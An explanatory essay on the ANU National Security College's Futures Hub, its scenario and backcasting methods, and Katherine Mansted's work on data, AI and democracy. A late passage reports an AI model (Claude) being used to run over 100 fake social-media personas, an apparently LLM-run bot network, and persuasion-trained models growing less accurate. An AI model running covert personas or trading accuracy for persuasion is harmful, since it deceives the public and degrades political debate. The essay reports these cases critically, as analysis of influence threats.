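# The ANU National Security College Futures Hub and Katherine Mansted's Work on Technology and Democracy

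## What are the College and its Futures Hub, and what was Katherine Mansted's part?

The National Security College is a joint body of the Australian government and the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. It trains public servants, teaches postgraduate students, publishes policy research and holds events on national security. One of its units, the Futures Hub, helps government agencies with futures analysis, the structured study of several plausible futures to test the decisions those agencies face today. The aim is to find where a plan would fail, without having to predict which future will occur.

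Katherine Mansted, a lawyer by training, led the College's public policy team. She wrote about how data, artificial intelligence and disinformation affect the contest between democracies and authoritarian states. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Other people directed the Hub, although her work and the Hub's came out of the same institution at about the same time.

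### A training school that grew

Kevin Rudd, then prime minister, announced the College in December 2009. His announcement, *National Security College* (Rudd, 2009), described a joint venture that would mainly run executive courses for senior security officials, building on a pilot course that Duncan Lewis, the government's National Security Adviser, had overseen that year. Government officials and university nominees would hold equal numbers of seats on the board, with Lewis as its first chairman. Michael L'Estrange, a former head of the Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, became founding executive director. At the opening on 24 April 2010, Rudd (2010), in *Building expertise in national security*, promised up to $17.3 million over four years to establish the College. Both announcements focus on training officials and helping them get to know their counterparts in other departments,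 and neither mentions a think tank or any study of the future.

Those came later, under Rory Medcalf, a former diplomat, journalist and intelligence analyst who has headed the College since 2015. In its profile *Rory Medcalf*, the College credits him with the expansion into policy work, futures analysis and briefings for parliamentarians. Nineteen Commonwealth departments and agencies now sponsor the College. It works under a charter agreed between government and university, which is meant to reconcile academic freedom with "the need to understand and respond to national policy priorities". These can conflict when, for example, a scholar concludes that a policy is a mistake but the department paying for the work wants help carrying it out.

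Teaching is still the core of the College's work. In *Message from the Deputy Head of College*, Andrew Ramsay (2026) reported record master's enrolments in the first semester of 2026 and more doctoral candidates than ever. He wrote that the College also taught more than 60 graduates from the Australian Submarine Agency, who went through a simulation of how the whole of government would handle a problem.

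Mansted worked in the policy arm of the ANU National Security College, which the College calls its "think tank" side. This arm publishes papers and a weekly podcast, holds confidential roundtables and runs dialogues with foreign experts. Its largest recent project was a public consultation on national security between November 2024 and February 2026. More than 20,000 Australians took part, including through three waves of surveys, and staff held nearly 500 conversations across every state and territory.

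The Futures Hub runs workshops, crisis simulations and training, nearly all for the public sector. According to the ANU National Security College, the Hub is not-for-profit and charges agencies enough to recover its costs. It has secure rooms and staff with security clearances, so officials can discuss sensitive matters there.

### Who led what

Ryan Young directed the Hub in 2020 and appears as its director again in 2022. Dayle Stanley arrived in March 2021 on secondment from the federal agriculture department, and by the time of her 2024 Fulbright scholarship she was leading the Hub as Chief Futures Officer, according to the conference biography *Dayle Stanley*. The two divided the work for a while. The credits of The National Security Podcast's *Mapping the future* list Young as Director, Research & Methods, and Stanley as Director, Strategy and Engagement.

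Stanley has since left. RAND's *Dayle Stanley* lists her as Head of Futures and Foresight at RAND Australia, the local branch of the American research organisation. It is unclear who runs the Hub now. The College's list of *Conference speakers* for March 2026 includes Laura Stewart, a Senior Advisor at the Hub, but no Hub director. The College's mid-2026 account of the Hub's travels, *Futures Hub strengthens foresight capability across the region*, also mentions Stewart but no head.

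Mansted's post was separate from this. The opening pages of Rasser (2021), *Networked*, a paper in a series she co-edited, give her title in February 2021 as Senior Adviser for Public Policy. Her current profile, ANU National Security College's *Katherine Mansted*, describes the job as leading the Public Policy team.

### Mansted's career and writing

Before joining the College, Mansted practised as a commercial solicitor at King & Wood Mallesons, served as an associate to a High Court judge and advised a Cabinet minister. She earned a master's degree in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School on a scholarship and became a fellow of the school's Belfer Center, which studies science and international affairs. There she studied how the information revolution affects older systems such as democracy and national defence, according to the Belfer Center's *Katherine Mansted*. She was also a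 non-resident fellow at the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a programme of the German Marshall Fund of the United States.

She then moved into business but has remained a Senior Fellow at the College. Policy Forum's *Katherine Mansted*, an earlier biography, lists her as Director of Cyber Intelligence at CyberCX, a security company, while she was also co-hosting the College's podcast. She has since become an Executive Director at CyberCX, and the United States Studies Centre's *Katherine Mansted* describes her as head of the company's global intelligence practice.

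Her main texts, in order of date:

- 2018: *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?*, with Eric Rosenbach of the Belfer Center, on how digital technology exposes democracies to manipulation.
- 2019: *The Geopolitics of Information*, also with Rosenbach, on information as a source of state power.
- 2019: *Activating People Power to Counter Foreign Interference and Coercion*, a College policy paper on bringing the public into the defence.
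- 2020: *Strong Yet Brittle*, for the Alliance for Securing Democracy, on the weaknesses of rule by digital censorship, propaganda and surveillance.
- 2021: *The Domestic Security Grey Zone*, a College paper on foreign influence that is lawful but harmful.
- 2025: *Why DeepSeek's breakthrough is Australia's new China challenge*, a newspaper article with Alastair MacGibbon of CyberCX, on high-risk foreign technology suppliers.

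### The Quad Tech Network

Mansted also edited other people's work. The College manages the Quad Tech Network, a research programme to connect academics and officials in Australia, India, Japan and the United States on technology and security. These four countries form the Quad, a diplomatic grouping. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade funded the network's first two phases, in 2020 and 2021. The network is "not an official Quad initiative", according to ANU National Security College's *Projects / Initiatives*, but the College has aligned its aims with those of the Quad's official working group on critical and emerging technology.

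In the first two phases the College commissioned papers from researchers in each country, with Mansted and Medcalf as series editors. Rasser, a former CIA officer then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, wrote one of them and thanked both editors for comments and substantive contributions. Rasser started from a contest between liberal democracies and authoritarian regimes, "largely a binary one", over the rules for using technology. Australia has the smallest economy of the four but good relations with each of the others, so Rasser thought it well placed to lead. The paper proposed shared monitoring of network intrusions, work with Japan on 5G equipment with open interfaces (so that buyers need not depend on a single supplier), a joint fund for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, and a Quad "research cloud" to give AI researchers computing power and data.

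Rasser calls Tencent "China's largest surveillance software company", an odd label for a firm best known for games and the messaging app WeChat. A strictly binary picture also fits poorly with Rasser's concession that democracies disagree among themselves about data rights.

A paper by Andreas Kuehn and Trisha Ray dealt only with 5G. According to the summary in Policy Forum's *A 5G risk and resilience framework for the Quad*, they wanted the four governments to adopt a common way of judging risk in network components and supply chains, so that each could decide where to focus its efforts.

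The Department of Home Affairs took over funding for the third phase, which added a meeting of officials and experts in Canberra in September 2023. Clare O'Neil, then the Home Affairs minister, gave the keynote speech at the network's dinner.

### Money and independence

The College receives government money, and part of its job is to open government policy to debate. In 2024 the government asked Peter Varghese, a former senior official, to examine how it funds strategic policy work. In his *Independent Review of Commonwealth funding for strategic policy work*, Varghese (2024) counted about $200 million across 622 agreements in five years. Only four of those agreements, including one with the College, covered operating costs such as salaries and rent. No recipient had competed for that money, and people in the field regularly raised concerns with Varghese about the appearance of favouritism.

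Varghese proposed extending the College's funding to June 2027 and then putting operating grants out to open tender every five years. This would make it harder for an incumbent to keep its funding without performing well. It would also give the government a regular opportunity to drop an institution that had annoyed it, and the institution would presumably know when each tender was due.

Control over the research agenda may matter more. Varghese wanted a committee of department heads to approve annual priorities for the whole field, and any organisation with operating funding to direct most of its ordinary work towards them. In its response, the Australian Government gave the choice of priorities to ministers. Choosing research topics is very different from dictating findings, but ministers have more reason than officials to avoid embarrassing questions.

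The Strategist went further in *Varghese review will undermine think tank independence* (2024). The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which publishes the site, had a stake in the outcome because Varghese had recommended ending funding for its Washington office. David Shoebridge, a Greens senator, objected to another proposal, that the government should have an observer on the board of any think tank whose operating costs it helps to meet. He said no "self-respecting independent think tank" would accept one, in a news report that an opposition senator reposted as *Foreign policy think tank ASPI in the firing line after Varghese review*.

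The College failed that standard long ago. Officials held half the seats on its original board, and it already had government observers when Varghese reported. Varghese thought observers were harmless because they take no part in decisions. He also noted that most organisations with observers found them useful, though grant recipients could be expected to say that to a government reviewer.

The Hub is closer to government than the rest of the College, because its clients are agencies and some of its staff are on loan from them. Stanley came from the agriculture department. ANU National Security College's *Samantha Kruber* profiles a Senior Advisor on secondment from Defence, and its *Matthew Lamb* profiles another from the National Anti-Corruption Commission. Secondments help because people who have worked inside a department know which advice it can use. But Varghese found that secondments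 often carry obligations to the home agency that limit a person's freedom to criticise policy, and recommended lifting every obligation except the duty to protect confidential information. These limits are probably a small problem for a private workshop, but they would be a larger one if the Hub published a judgement on a department's plans.

The College's charter, however, requires it to work independently in the national interest, according to ANU National Security College's *About the host*, and the College describes itself as "strictly apolitical". This claim has some outside support. The foreign minister and the opposition's foreign affairs spokesperson both back its briefings for parliamentarians, and Varghese judged that university-based think tanks generally have well-developed rules on corporate and philanthropic donors. Those rules do less to protect independence when a funder is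 also a founder.

The Department of Home Affairs funded the research behind Mansted's 2021 paper on foreign influence, a subject in which the department has a direct interest. Mansted disclosed the funding in the paper and wrote that the views were hers alone. This disclosure is the normal safeguard and lets readers allow for the department's interest, but they cannot tell from it whether the funding affected which questions she took up.

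Mansted's commercial interest came later. Her biography printed in February 2021 lists only the College and the Alliance for Securing Democracy as affiliations, so there is no good reason to think CyberCX's business influenced the papers she wrote up to then. The company began in 2019 as a merger of 12 smaller firms and had about 1,400 staff when the global consulting firm Accenture agreed to buy it, according to Insurance Journal's *Accenture to Buy Australian Cybersecurity Firm CyberCX for Reported $650 Million* (2025). CyberCX now describes itself as part of Accenture and sells security services to public and private organisations.

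This matters for the 2025 article, whose co-author, MacGibbon, was the company's chief strategy officer and had once been the government's national cybersecurity coordinator. The College lists the article on its *Cyber and technology* page and summarises its case for a public framework on high-risk foreign vendors, which would cover critical infrastructure, democratic institutions and government. Organisations under such a framework would probably need outside help to check their suppliers, and CyberCX sells security advice. The argument may still be right, and people who handle intrusions for a living know things that academics don't. But readers should weigh it as the view of two industry executives rather than as a College paper.

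## How does the Futures Hub study the future, and does it help?

Futures analysts doubt that anyone can accurately forecast the conditions a policy will face in ten years, so they use scenarios, which are written descriptions of possible futures.

A forecaster puts a probability on an event, such as a 70% chance that a law will pass by June. One forecast proves little, because the law may fail even if 70% was a sensible figure. But over hundreds of forecasts, anyone can check whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time, as they should. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the law passes and 0.49 if it fails, and lower is better. A scenario usually has no probability attached, so it can't be scored this way.

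The Hub's staff deliberately leave out probabilities when they study the future. Three of them helped write *Policy Fit for the Future*, the Australian government's handbook on the subject, known as the Futures Primer. In it, Hartigan, Horobin and colleagues (2024) tell policy teams to prefer scenarios that are "just barely plausible", since many important events looked implausible until they happened. Their default horizon is ten years, and they suggest ordinary risk planning for anything under three years.

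Not everyone separates exploring possible futures from forecasting likely ones. The British Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight 2025* (2025) defines futures work as covering both probable and possible developments. APS Academy's *Futures* page lists a course for Australian public servants that teaches forecasting and scenario building together.

### Three techniques

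Lachlan Wilson, Ryan Young and Anastasia Kapetas, all then at the Hub, described its key techniques in *Navigating Uncertainty*, a four-page ANU National Security College paper from June 2020. The Primer has fuller instructions.

A team can begin by considering the political, economic, social, technological, environmental and legal aspects of its problem. This makes it harder for specialists to consider only their own field. The team then has a list of drivers, which are forces that could change the conditions a policy has to work in.

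The team then sorts the drivers by impact and uncertainty. Uncertainty here means how wide the range of possible outcomes is. Hartigan and colleagues say that workshop groups often confuse it with probability. For example, an agency may be certain that AI will affect jobs but not know whether it will replace workers or assist them.

The team puts drivers with large, well-understood effects straight into the plan. It uses those with large but uncertain effects to build what Wilson, Young and Kapetas call alternate worlds. The team picks two of these uncertain drivers, turns each into a scale from low to high, and crosses the scales to get four futures. It then writes a short history of how each future could come about. The two drivers shouldn't depend closely on each other. Immigration and population growth would make a poor pair, because immigration largely determines population growth.

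Participants then stress-test the policies by assuming that one scenario is true and judging every policy in it before moving to the next. A policy that does well in all or most scenarios is robust, one that does well in some and badly in others is contingent, and one that does badly in most is ineffective.

In backcasting, the team imagines a very good or very bad future and works backwards, asking what must have happened just before each step until it reaches the present. This produces signposts, which are events that would suggest the imagined future is getting closer. Hartigan and colleagues want these to include changes in the world, such as new habits or technologies, as well as government actions. They admit that some groups find backcasting very slow.

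### An illustration: AI and benefit claims

Suppose an agency must decide how far to use AI in assessing welfare claims. In October 2023 the Australian government published a briefing on how AI might affect the trustworthiness of public services, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Fit for the future*.

Using the lenses, the agency might identify a court ruling on automated decisions, or a recession that doubles the number of claims. It chooses two drivers, how reliable AI becomes at this work and how far the public trusts it. They aren't fully independent, since trust should partly follow reliability, but people can distrust a reliable system or trust an unreliable one.

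It considers three policies. Under full automation, AI decides claims and staff see only the appeals. Under assisted assessment, AI makes a recommendation and an official decides. Under the staff-only policy, the agency doesn't use AI. A policy succeeds if the agency decides claims correctly and reasonably quickly, and if claimants accept the process.

| Future | Full automation | Assisted assessment | Staff only |
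|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliable and trusted | Holds up | Holds up | Fails: needless delays |
| AI reliable but distrusted | Fails: claimants reject machine decisions | Holds up | Holds up |
| AI unreliable but trusted | Fails: wrong refusals go unnoticed | Fails: officials approve bad advice | Holds up |
| AI unreliable and distrusted | Fails: errors and public anger | Holds up: officials catch most errors | Holds up |
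| Futures in which it holds up | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

The table shows that keeping an official in charge is a safeguard only if officials are suspicious enough to check the machine's advice. An agency might assume that it works in every case.

The count gives equal weight to the four futures, which may not be equally important. If the agency gives them probabilities of 40%, 20%, 10% and 30%, in the order of the table, assisted assessment has a 90% chance of holding up, compared with 60% for staff only and 40% for full automation. This breaks the tie. If the agency swaps the 40% and the 10%, staff only has a 90% chance and assisted assessment has a 60% chance.

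The severity of each failure can change the answer again. Wrongly refusing people money for food and rent is worse than making them wait. If a failure through wrong refusals does 10 units of harm and a failure through delay does 2, then with the original probabilities the expected harm is 0.10 × 10 = 1.0 from assisted assessment and 0.40 × 2 = 0.8 from staff-only assessment. Staff-only assessment now looks better, although it is four times as likely to fail. On these figures, assisted assessment does less expected harm only if reliable, trusted AI is more than five times as likely as unreliable, trusted AI. The agency could run trials to learn something about these probabilities.

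Backcasting from the future in which people trust unreliable AI would also help. In that future, officials were approving nearly every recommendation just before the scandal. Before that, managers had stopped rechecking a sample of claims by hand, and earlier still they had started rewarding speed. The agency can watch for all three signs, so it could try assisted assessment now and keep a plan for withdrawing it.

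A defender of the Hub's approach could reply that invented probabilities are worse than none, and that officials would spend the workshop arguing about whether 40% should be 35%. I think these are good reasons to leave numbers out of the first discussion, but weak reasons to leave them out of the decision.

An agency that chooses a policy is betting on some futures over others, even if it doesn't assign them probabilities. Hartigan and colleagues reintroduce likelihood later, when they advise keeping contingent policies in reserve in case the matching scenario "becomes likely".

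### Small teams inside departments

Wilson, Young and Kapetas wanted every federal department and large agency to have a futures unit of at least three or four people. They wrote early in the Covid-19 pandemic, which had caught many departments by surprise.

They argued that units could be small because a unit doesn't need its own expert on everything. They thought its staff should read widely, borrow expertise from universities, industry and other agencies, and teach colleagues to use the techniques in their ordinary work. They didn't want agencies to leave thinking about the future to specialists. They also thought a unit needed senior executives' backing to question established views and work across departments.

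They cited Singapore, Britain, Finland and Canada as the countries with the most established futures teams, but they didn't compare units of different sizes. Three or four people may be all that a department would agree to pay for. The Hub, which helps agencies set up such units, also had an interest in the advice. Hartigan and colleagues later found dedicated futures teams "hard to build and easy to cut" when urgent work arrives, and a team of four is presumably easier to cut than most.

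The Hub supports these teams through the Australian Public Service (APS) Strategic Futures Network. About 25 agencies belonged in 2020. Any state or federal government employee can now join, as can academics who work on government or foresight. The network meets quarterly, usually online. The college bars private consultants from joining, but the Hub sometimes invites them to speak.

The Hub can also call on a Futures Council, an advisory group whose members can contribute through workshops, surveys and scenario building. In 2020 it consisted of former heads of organisations, academics and writers. Mechanical Dolphin's *Appointment to Futures Council, National Security College, Australia*, a notice from a member, describes the council as international.

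### What the Hub has produced

In 2019 Young and Odette Meli wrote a report on what an Australian Federal Police investigative team should look like in 2030. Meli had founded and led the force's Strategic Insights Centre, according to The National Security Podcast. In a later paper, Wilson, Young and Kapetas called the report "influential" and wrote that it had informed discussions with police partners abroad. Young co-wrote both, and the later paper does not identify any police decision that the report changed.

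In 2023 the Hub prepared a study for the panel of the Universities Accord, a large government review of higher education. *Future Disruptions for Australian Universities* (Young, 2023) argues that the main danger was to how universities fund themselves. International students' fees subsidise research, research lifts a university's ranking, and the ranking attracts more international students. A competitor that only teaches doesn't have to fund research, so it could offer cheaper or better courses.

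Young expected AI to make this competition worse. AI could tailor teaching to each student and perhaps replace much existing teaching. Its ability to write passable academic work also undermined the usual forms of assessment. Young expected large gains in research productivity too, citing a Harvard study in which consultants using AI were 25% more productive and their work was 40% higher in quality. Weaker performers gained most, which could narrow the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged students but would also help outsiders compete with established experts.

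Young thought universities were highly unlikely to become unnecessary within a decade or two, because governments rely on them to certify skills. But if others could teach better or more cheaply, universities might matter mainly as testing centres.

The study's evidence was fairly thin. Most of the expert input came from one online roundtable in September 2023, with nine listed contributors, including the College's own head, Rory Medcalf. Young also drew on published research. Young declined to recommend an ideal future, on the grounds that this depended on choices about values, but the study still included suggestions, such as aligning university teaching with research on how people learn.

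The Primer followed in 2024, with nine core techniques, templates and timed workshop plans. The Primer warns in its page on generative AI that AI "can write for you, but it cannot think for you". This is now outdated, since AI systems carry out long research and programming tasks with little help. The advice to use AI to look for gaps in a team's findings has held up better, as has the point that people must decide for themselves what future they want.

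The Indo-Pacific Futures project looked at the wider region. It was meant to bring together policy officials from across government, according to APS Academy's *Strategic policy*. For an episode on critical technology, The National Security Podcast's *Indo-Pacific Futures* interviewed specialists in fields including synthetic biology, Earth observation, robotics and AI about which technologies could plausibly shape the region. The Japanese Embassy supported the project, and the College said it kept its editorial independence.

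More recently, the Hub ran a training programme in Queensland on the 2032 Olympic and Paralympic Games. State and federal officials considered pressure on housing and public transport, biosecurity risks and competing stories about who belongs in the community. At a regional security meeting in Suva, Fiji, the Hub led a day of discussion on the Pacific in 2045 and 2060. ANU National Security College reported that the sessions helped turn long-term ideas into practical priorities, but didn't name those priorities.

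### Does it change decisions?

*Building Foresight Capability* (Washington, 2022) records a discussion among officials from Singapore, the Australian government, New South Wales and South Australia, with Young there to draw out the lessons. The officials said the value of foresight work is hard to prove, because years can pass between a warning and the event, and it is difficult to show that an exercise improved a decision. They suggested interim signs of success, such as more requests for foresight work, invitations to join policy projects and public servants trying the tools themselves. However, these are signs of popularity, and a fashionable method could produce them even if it didn't work.

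Official accounts of the Primer and the training around it don't measure their effects. On its *Futures and foresight capability* page, the Australian Public Service Commission counts more than 40 training, pilot and consultation exercises but doesn't say how many policies changed. Lavery and Verma call the Primer a success story without giving a measure, and they work in the prime minister's department, which led the project. The Primer's language has spread, however. NSW Health's *Strategic Foresight resources* page, dated June 2026, defines foresight in almost the same words.

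Hartigan and colleagues come closer to showing an effect on decisions. In 2023 the prime minister's department held workshops in which policy teams explored how climate change might affect their areas. The resulting report led to debate among senior executives, who then commissioned further policy work. Separate workshops for senior officials from across government also led to new policy projects. These were decisions, but Hartigan and colleagues don't report what came of the projects or whether officials would have started them anyway. The department ran the workshops itself, so they are better evidence for the method than for the Hub.

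*Future of work in 2035* (2024), a British government case study of Australian work, similarly credits a 2015 scenario study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, with inspiring policies to develop a digital workforce. The Hub didn't do that scenario study either.

The best argument for scenarios is that they expose hidden assumptions. *Universities thriving in a changing world* (Young, 2023), an April 2023 submission to the universities review, questioned the assumption that enrolments would keep growing. Birth rates were falling, foreign universities were recruiting Australians online, and technology companies were offering their own qualifications. A planner who has assumed growth without noticing can use that list to ask what happens to the budget if enrolments stop growing.

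The review later called for an increase to 1.8 million university places by 2050, according to ResearchCareer's *Uni shift spelled out*. The panel may still have considered Young's warning, since a government can set a target because it wants growth, without expecting it. This makes the warning's influence hard to trace, even though the client and the final recommendation are both public.

The main objection is that scenario writers are rarely scored for accuracy. In December 2020 Young wrote that the pandemic had probably reduced international student numbers permanently and that domestic demand would probably rise. By November 2023 Young was citing an article titled "Australia Recovers with Foreign Students, but Not Domestic", which is nearly the reverse. The 2020 paper had also raised the possibility that Australia would become more attractive to foreign students, and it included a notice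 that papers in the series weren't predictions. A reader who planned for both outcomes would have been well prepared, unlike one who relied on the word "likely". Because the paper gave no probability, the size of the mistake can't be judged.

The Hub could keep its scenarios and still make some of this work testable. Officials could write down which policy they favour and why before a workshop, just after it and a year later. Comparing them with similar teams that hadn't yet had a workshop would help separate the workshop's effect from the effect of outside events. The Hub could also attach dates and probabilities to the signposts from backcasting. In the benefits example, officials could estimate the chance that they will be overruling fewer than one in a hundred AI recommendations by 2028, and the agency could then check its own records to see whether that happened.

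## Why did Mansted think data and AI would change the contest between states?

Mansted thought computers that could learn from data had made almost any information useful to a government. A state with enough data could persuade foreigners, make better decisions and grow richer. It could also hurt a rival by stealing or corrupting the rival's data. She set this out in two papers with Eric Rosenbach, then argued on her own in 2020 that the governments most eager for digital control were making themselves fragile.

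### Information as power

In *The Geopolitics of Information*, Rosenbach and Mansted (2019) divide information power into four abilities: to influence, to decide, to create wealth and to communicate. Social media increased governments' ability to influence by letting them reach foreign voters directly. Machine learning increased their ability to decide. The 1880 US census had only 26 questions but took eight years to process, whereas software can now find patterns in more records than any staff could read. Data also creates wealth by helping firms target customers and improve products. Fast, secure communication is the oldest of the four, and the paper's example is a British admiral who destroyed French semaphore towers during the Napoleonic Wars.

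In 1998 the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye treated information as strategic only if it belonged to a narrow class, such as state secrets. Personal and commercial information mattered little to governments. Rosenbach and Mansted thought this distinction was breaking down. Software that recognises friends in photographs can be adapted to recognise soldiers. Health and location records can help a spy blackmail an official, and social media data can show which voters are most likely to believe a divisive story.

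States have a reason to hoard data. A company with more data can build a better product, which attracts more users, who supply more data. Some leaders believed countries would compete in the same way and the winner would take everything. China, Russia and India passed laws to keep certain data at home or limit foreign firms' access to it.

The same belief makes stealing data attractive. In 2017 hackers took personal and financial information on at least 143 million Americans from Equifax, a credit reporting agency. Rosenbach and Mansted suspected China, whose banks and insurers had collected less of this kind of data than American ones had. US prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft in 2020, and China denied it.

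The paper was less accurate about what AI developers would need. It described good data as the main requirement, now that writing a good learning algorithm no longer took exceptional talent. It also cited a former Baidu executive's prediction that China's huge online population would make the country the leading technological power. But later language models learned largely from public text, which firms in many countries can collect, and advanced chips turned out to be much scarcer.

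### Corrupted data

Most state hackers had stolen data or shut systems down. Rosenbach and Mansted expected more of them to alter data and leave the system running. For example, a bank's software might learn from past loans which businesses are likely to repay. An attacker who inserted false defaults for one industry could make the bank turn away good borrowers while the system appeared normal to its staff.

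Their example was Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant while sending false readings to the monitoring system. Stuxnet shows that false data can hide sabotage, but because it attacked industrial controls, it doesn't show how easily an attacker could mislead a model trained on millions of records. Even a failed attack may do harm, since people who suspect tampering may stop trusting a market or a government.

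This is why the paper treats privacy as a matter of national security. A company that protects its customers' data leaves less for a foreign intelligence service to steal or use in propaganda. Rosenbach and Mansted wanted a national US privacy law, incentives for strong encryption and limits on foreign ownership of important information companies. They also suggested new competition law, because a flaw in one dominant platform can expose a whole country. Other proposals, such as more visas for skilled workers and faster approval of 5G equipment, were meant to help American firms compete.

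Rosenbach and Mansted's riskiest proposal was a threat that governments attacking democracies with disinformation would risk losing control of information at home. Their paper argues that these governments value that control as highly as physical security. The threat might therefore deter them, but it might also turn a limited dispute into what they see as a fight for survival. Rosenbach and Mansted warned leaders not to take this course lightly and called for more work on how such contests escalate.

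### Why authoritarian governments want digital control

In an earlier paper, *Can Democracy Survive in the Information Age?*, Rosenbach and Mansted (2018) described democracies as digital "glass houses", made vulnerable by weak ways of separating fact from fiction, long election campaigns, profit-driven technology companies and poor government coordination. But they suspected that authoritarian states might prove more fragile in the long run. In 2015 Chinese hackers flooded GitHub, an American site for sharing computer code, with traffic because it hosted tools for evading Chinese censorship. The attack suggests that the Chinese government was not confident of its hold on information.

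In *Strong Yet Brittle*, Mansted (2020) developed this point into an account of digital authoritarianism, meaning rule that relies on digital censorship, propaganda and surveillance. She thought governments adopted it mainly because they were insecure. Without real elections, they depend on delivering good results and suppressing dissent, and the worse the results, the more suppression they need. The internet makes suppression harder because it helps opponents find one another, but these governments can't switch it off because they need it for economic growth and their own propaganda.

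Mansted also thought that digital records can tell officials some of what they would otherwise learn from elections and a free press, and that surveillance and penalties may make strangers willing to do business where trust is low. She added that advanced technology is a symbol of national progress, and that leaders in Russia, China and Iran see it as a way to catch up with the United States.

### How control can backfire

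Mansted listed eight weaknesses, the central one being that legitimacy built on control is brittle. A government needs censorship most during a crisis, when it has no good results to point to, which is also when a leak can do the most damage. If people who privately oppose the government discover how many others agree with them, they may decide it is safe to protest.

Control also stops leaders from learning what is going wrong. Officials who expect punishment for bad news will hide it, and surveillance can make them more careful about hiding it. In Wuhan, local officials and hospital administrators suppressed reports of the new coronavirus and punished doctors who raised the alarm, so the central government and other provinces lost time they could have used to contain the virus. Once Beijing acted, it used health apps and commercial data to enforce lockdowns quickly. Mansted accepted this,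 but thought honest reporting from below might have made such harsh measures unnecessary.

She cited an early modelling study which suggested that China could have prevented 95% of its cases by acting three weeks sooner. The study doesn't show that a more open government would have acted in time. Several democracies had weeks of public warning in early 2020 and still reacted slowly. Wuhan is good evidence that fear suppresses information, but weaker evidence that democracies handle epidemics better.

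Mansted also warned that AI systems can fail suddenly and on a large scale. They find correlations without necessarily identifying causes, so a system may work well until conditions change, and officials may not be able to tell why it failed. She compared this to building a city with asbestos. Her main example was a failure or sabotage of China's social credit system, but in practice that system is a patchwork of blacklists and ratings, many of them for companies, so it is less likely to collapse all at once.

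Democracies make this kind of mistake too. Australia's Robodebt scheme used automated calculations to demand money unlawfully from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, and it ran for about four years. Courts, journalists and opposition politicians eventually helped to stop it. Mansted's argument requires only that democracies are more likely to correct such mistakes, which is plausible, but Robodebt suggests that they can be very slow to do so.

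### Do digital tools keep autocrats in power?

Mansted acknowledged the opposing view, citing *The Digital Dictators* (2020) by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. It found that, of 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017, the 37 that collapsed had used less digital repression on average than those that survived. This is probably because surveillance helps police find organisers before a protest grows, and lets them arrest a few people instead of angering a whole town. Weber (2025) similarly argued in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* that AI was making repression smarter and cheaper, and that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to export it.

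The comparison doesn't prove that digital repression caused the dictatorships to survive, because rich and stable dictatorships can afford more surveillance. But it is still a difficulty for Mansted's theory. A brittle government looks strong until it collapses, so almost any period of calm is compatible with the theory.

The Chinese protests of November 2022 partly test Mansted's argument about digital control. Crowds in several cities demonstrated against Covid restrictions despite heavy censorship, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. Much as Mansted would have expected, digital control had not prevented the protests or given leaders enough warning to avoid them. Yet the Party stayed in power and kept its surveillance system. So far, her claim that digital control leads to bad decisions has better support than her claim that it endangers the regime.

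### The five-year forecast about AI propaganda

In May 2019 Rosenbach and Mansted predicted that within five years AI would let propagandists automate mass campaigns, target the people most vulnerable to manipulation, fake audio and video cheaply, and use live feedback to improve their messages. The economic reason, according to their 2018 paper, is that once the software exists, creating another fake account or trying to influence another person costs almost nothing.

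They were roughly right about automation. In August 2024 CyberCX described "Green Cicada", a network of at least 5,000 X accounts that it linked to China and thought a language model was running. The accounts mainly amplified divisive political arguments in the United States. Mansted worked at CyberCX, so its report isn't independent confirmation of her forecast. But in 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a commercial operator had used its model Claude to manage more than 100 fake personas and decide when each should comment, like or share. People still chose the clients and the aims. The personas reached tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral.

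The 2018 paper combines two parts of targeting, finding susceptible people and writing something suited to each of them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the second part in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), using 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain, on hundreds of political issues. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The experiments didn't test whether a propagandist could do better by choosing the most gullible audience, so this part of the forecast remains open.

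The same study supports the prediction about feedback, at least in the laboratory. Extra training for persuasion, some of it using data on which replies had changed people's minds, made models up to 51% more persuasive. At that rate, a conversation that would have moved someone 10 points on a 100-point scale would move them about 15. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

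In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a fake recording of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1. An American political consultant had commissioned it, so foreign governments were not the only ones to benefit from the technology. Biden won the primary, but that doesn't show whether the calls stopped anyone from voting.

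The forecast was therefore accurate about what propagandists would be able to do, but that doesn't show that they have changed many opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI can persuade people who listen. Participants in an experiment agree to talk to a chatbot and pay attention to it, while a propagandist has to win attention from people who are scrolling past. Counting fake accounts, or even the replies they receive, can't show that a covert campaign has persuaded people.

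### Did Chinese firms neglect basic research?

Mansted expected conceptual research, which she called arguably "the real engine of AI advancement", to keep thriving in open societies. She saw a risk that Chinese companies would pursue quick commercial results instead. State targets reward visible achievements, protected monopolies have less need to innovate, and limits on international collaboration cut researchers off from new ideas.

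In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) found it competitive with OpenAI's models despite American restrictions on chip exports. It attributed the progress of DeepSeek and other Chinese developers to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and to clever engineering. They also saved computing power by using a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text.

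A defender of Mansted could say that DeepSeek's work was applied. *Here is Australia's opportunity amid the rise of DeepSeek*, from the United States Studies Centre, notes that many of the techniques were old, including the mixture of experts. But DeepSeek also showed that a model could learn to reason from rewards alone, without first copying worked solutions, and it published the method. In this case the Chinese company was more open than OpenAI, which had released a reasoning model four months earlier and kept the details secret.

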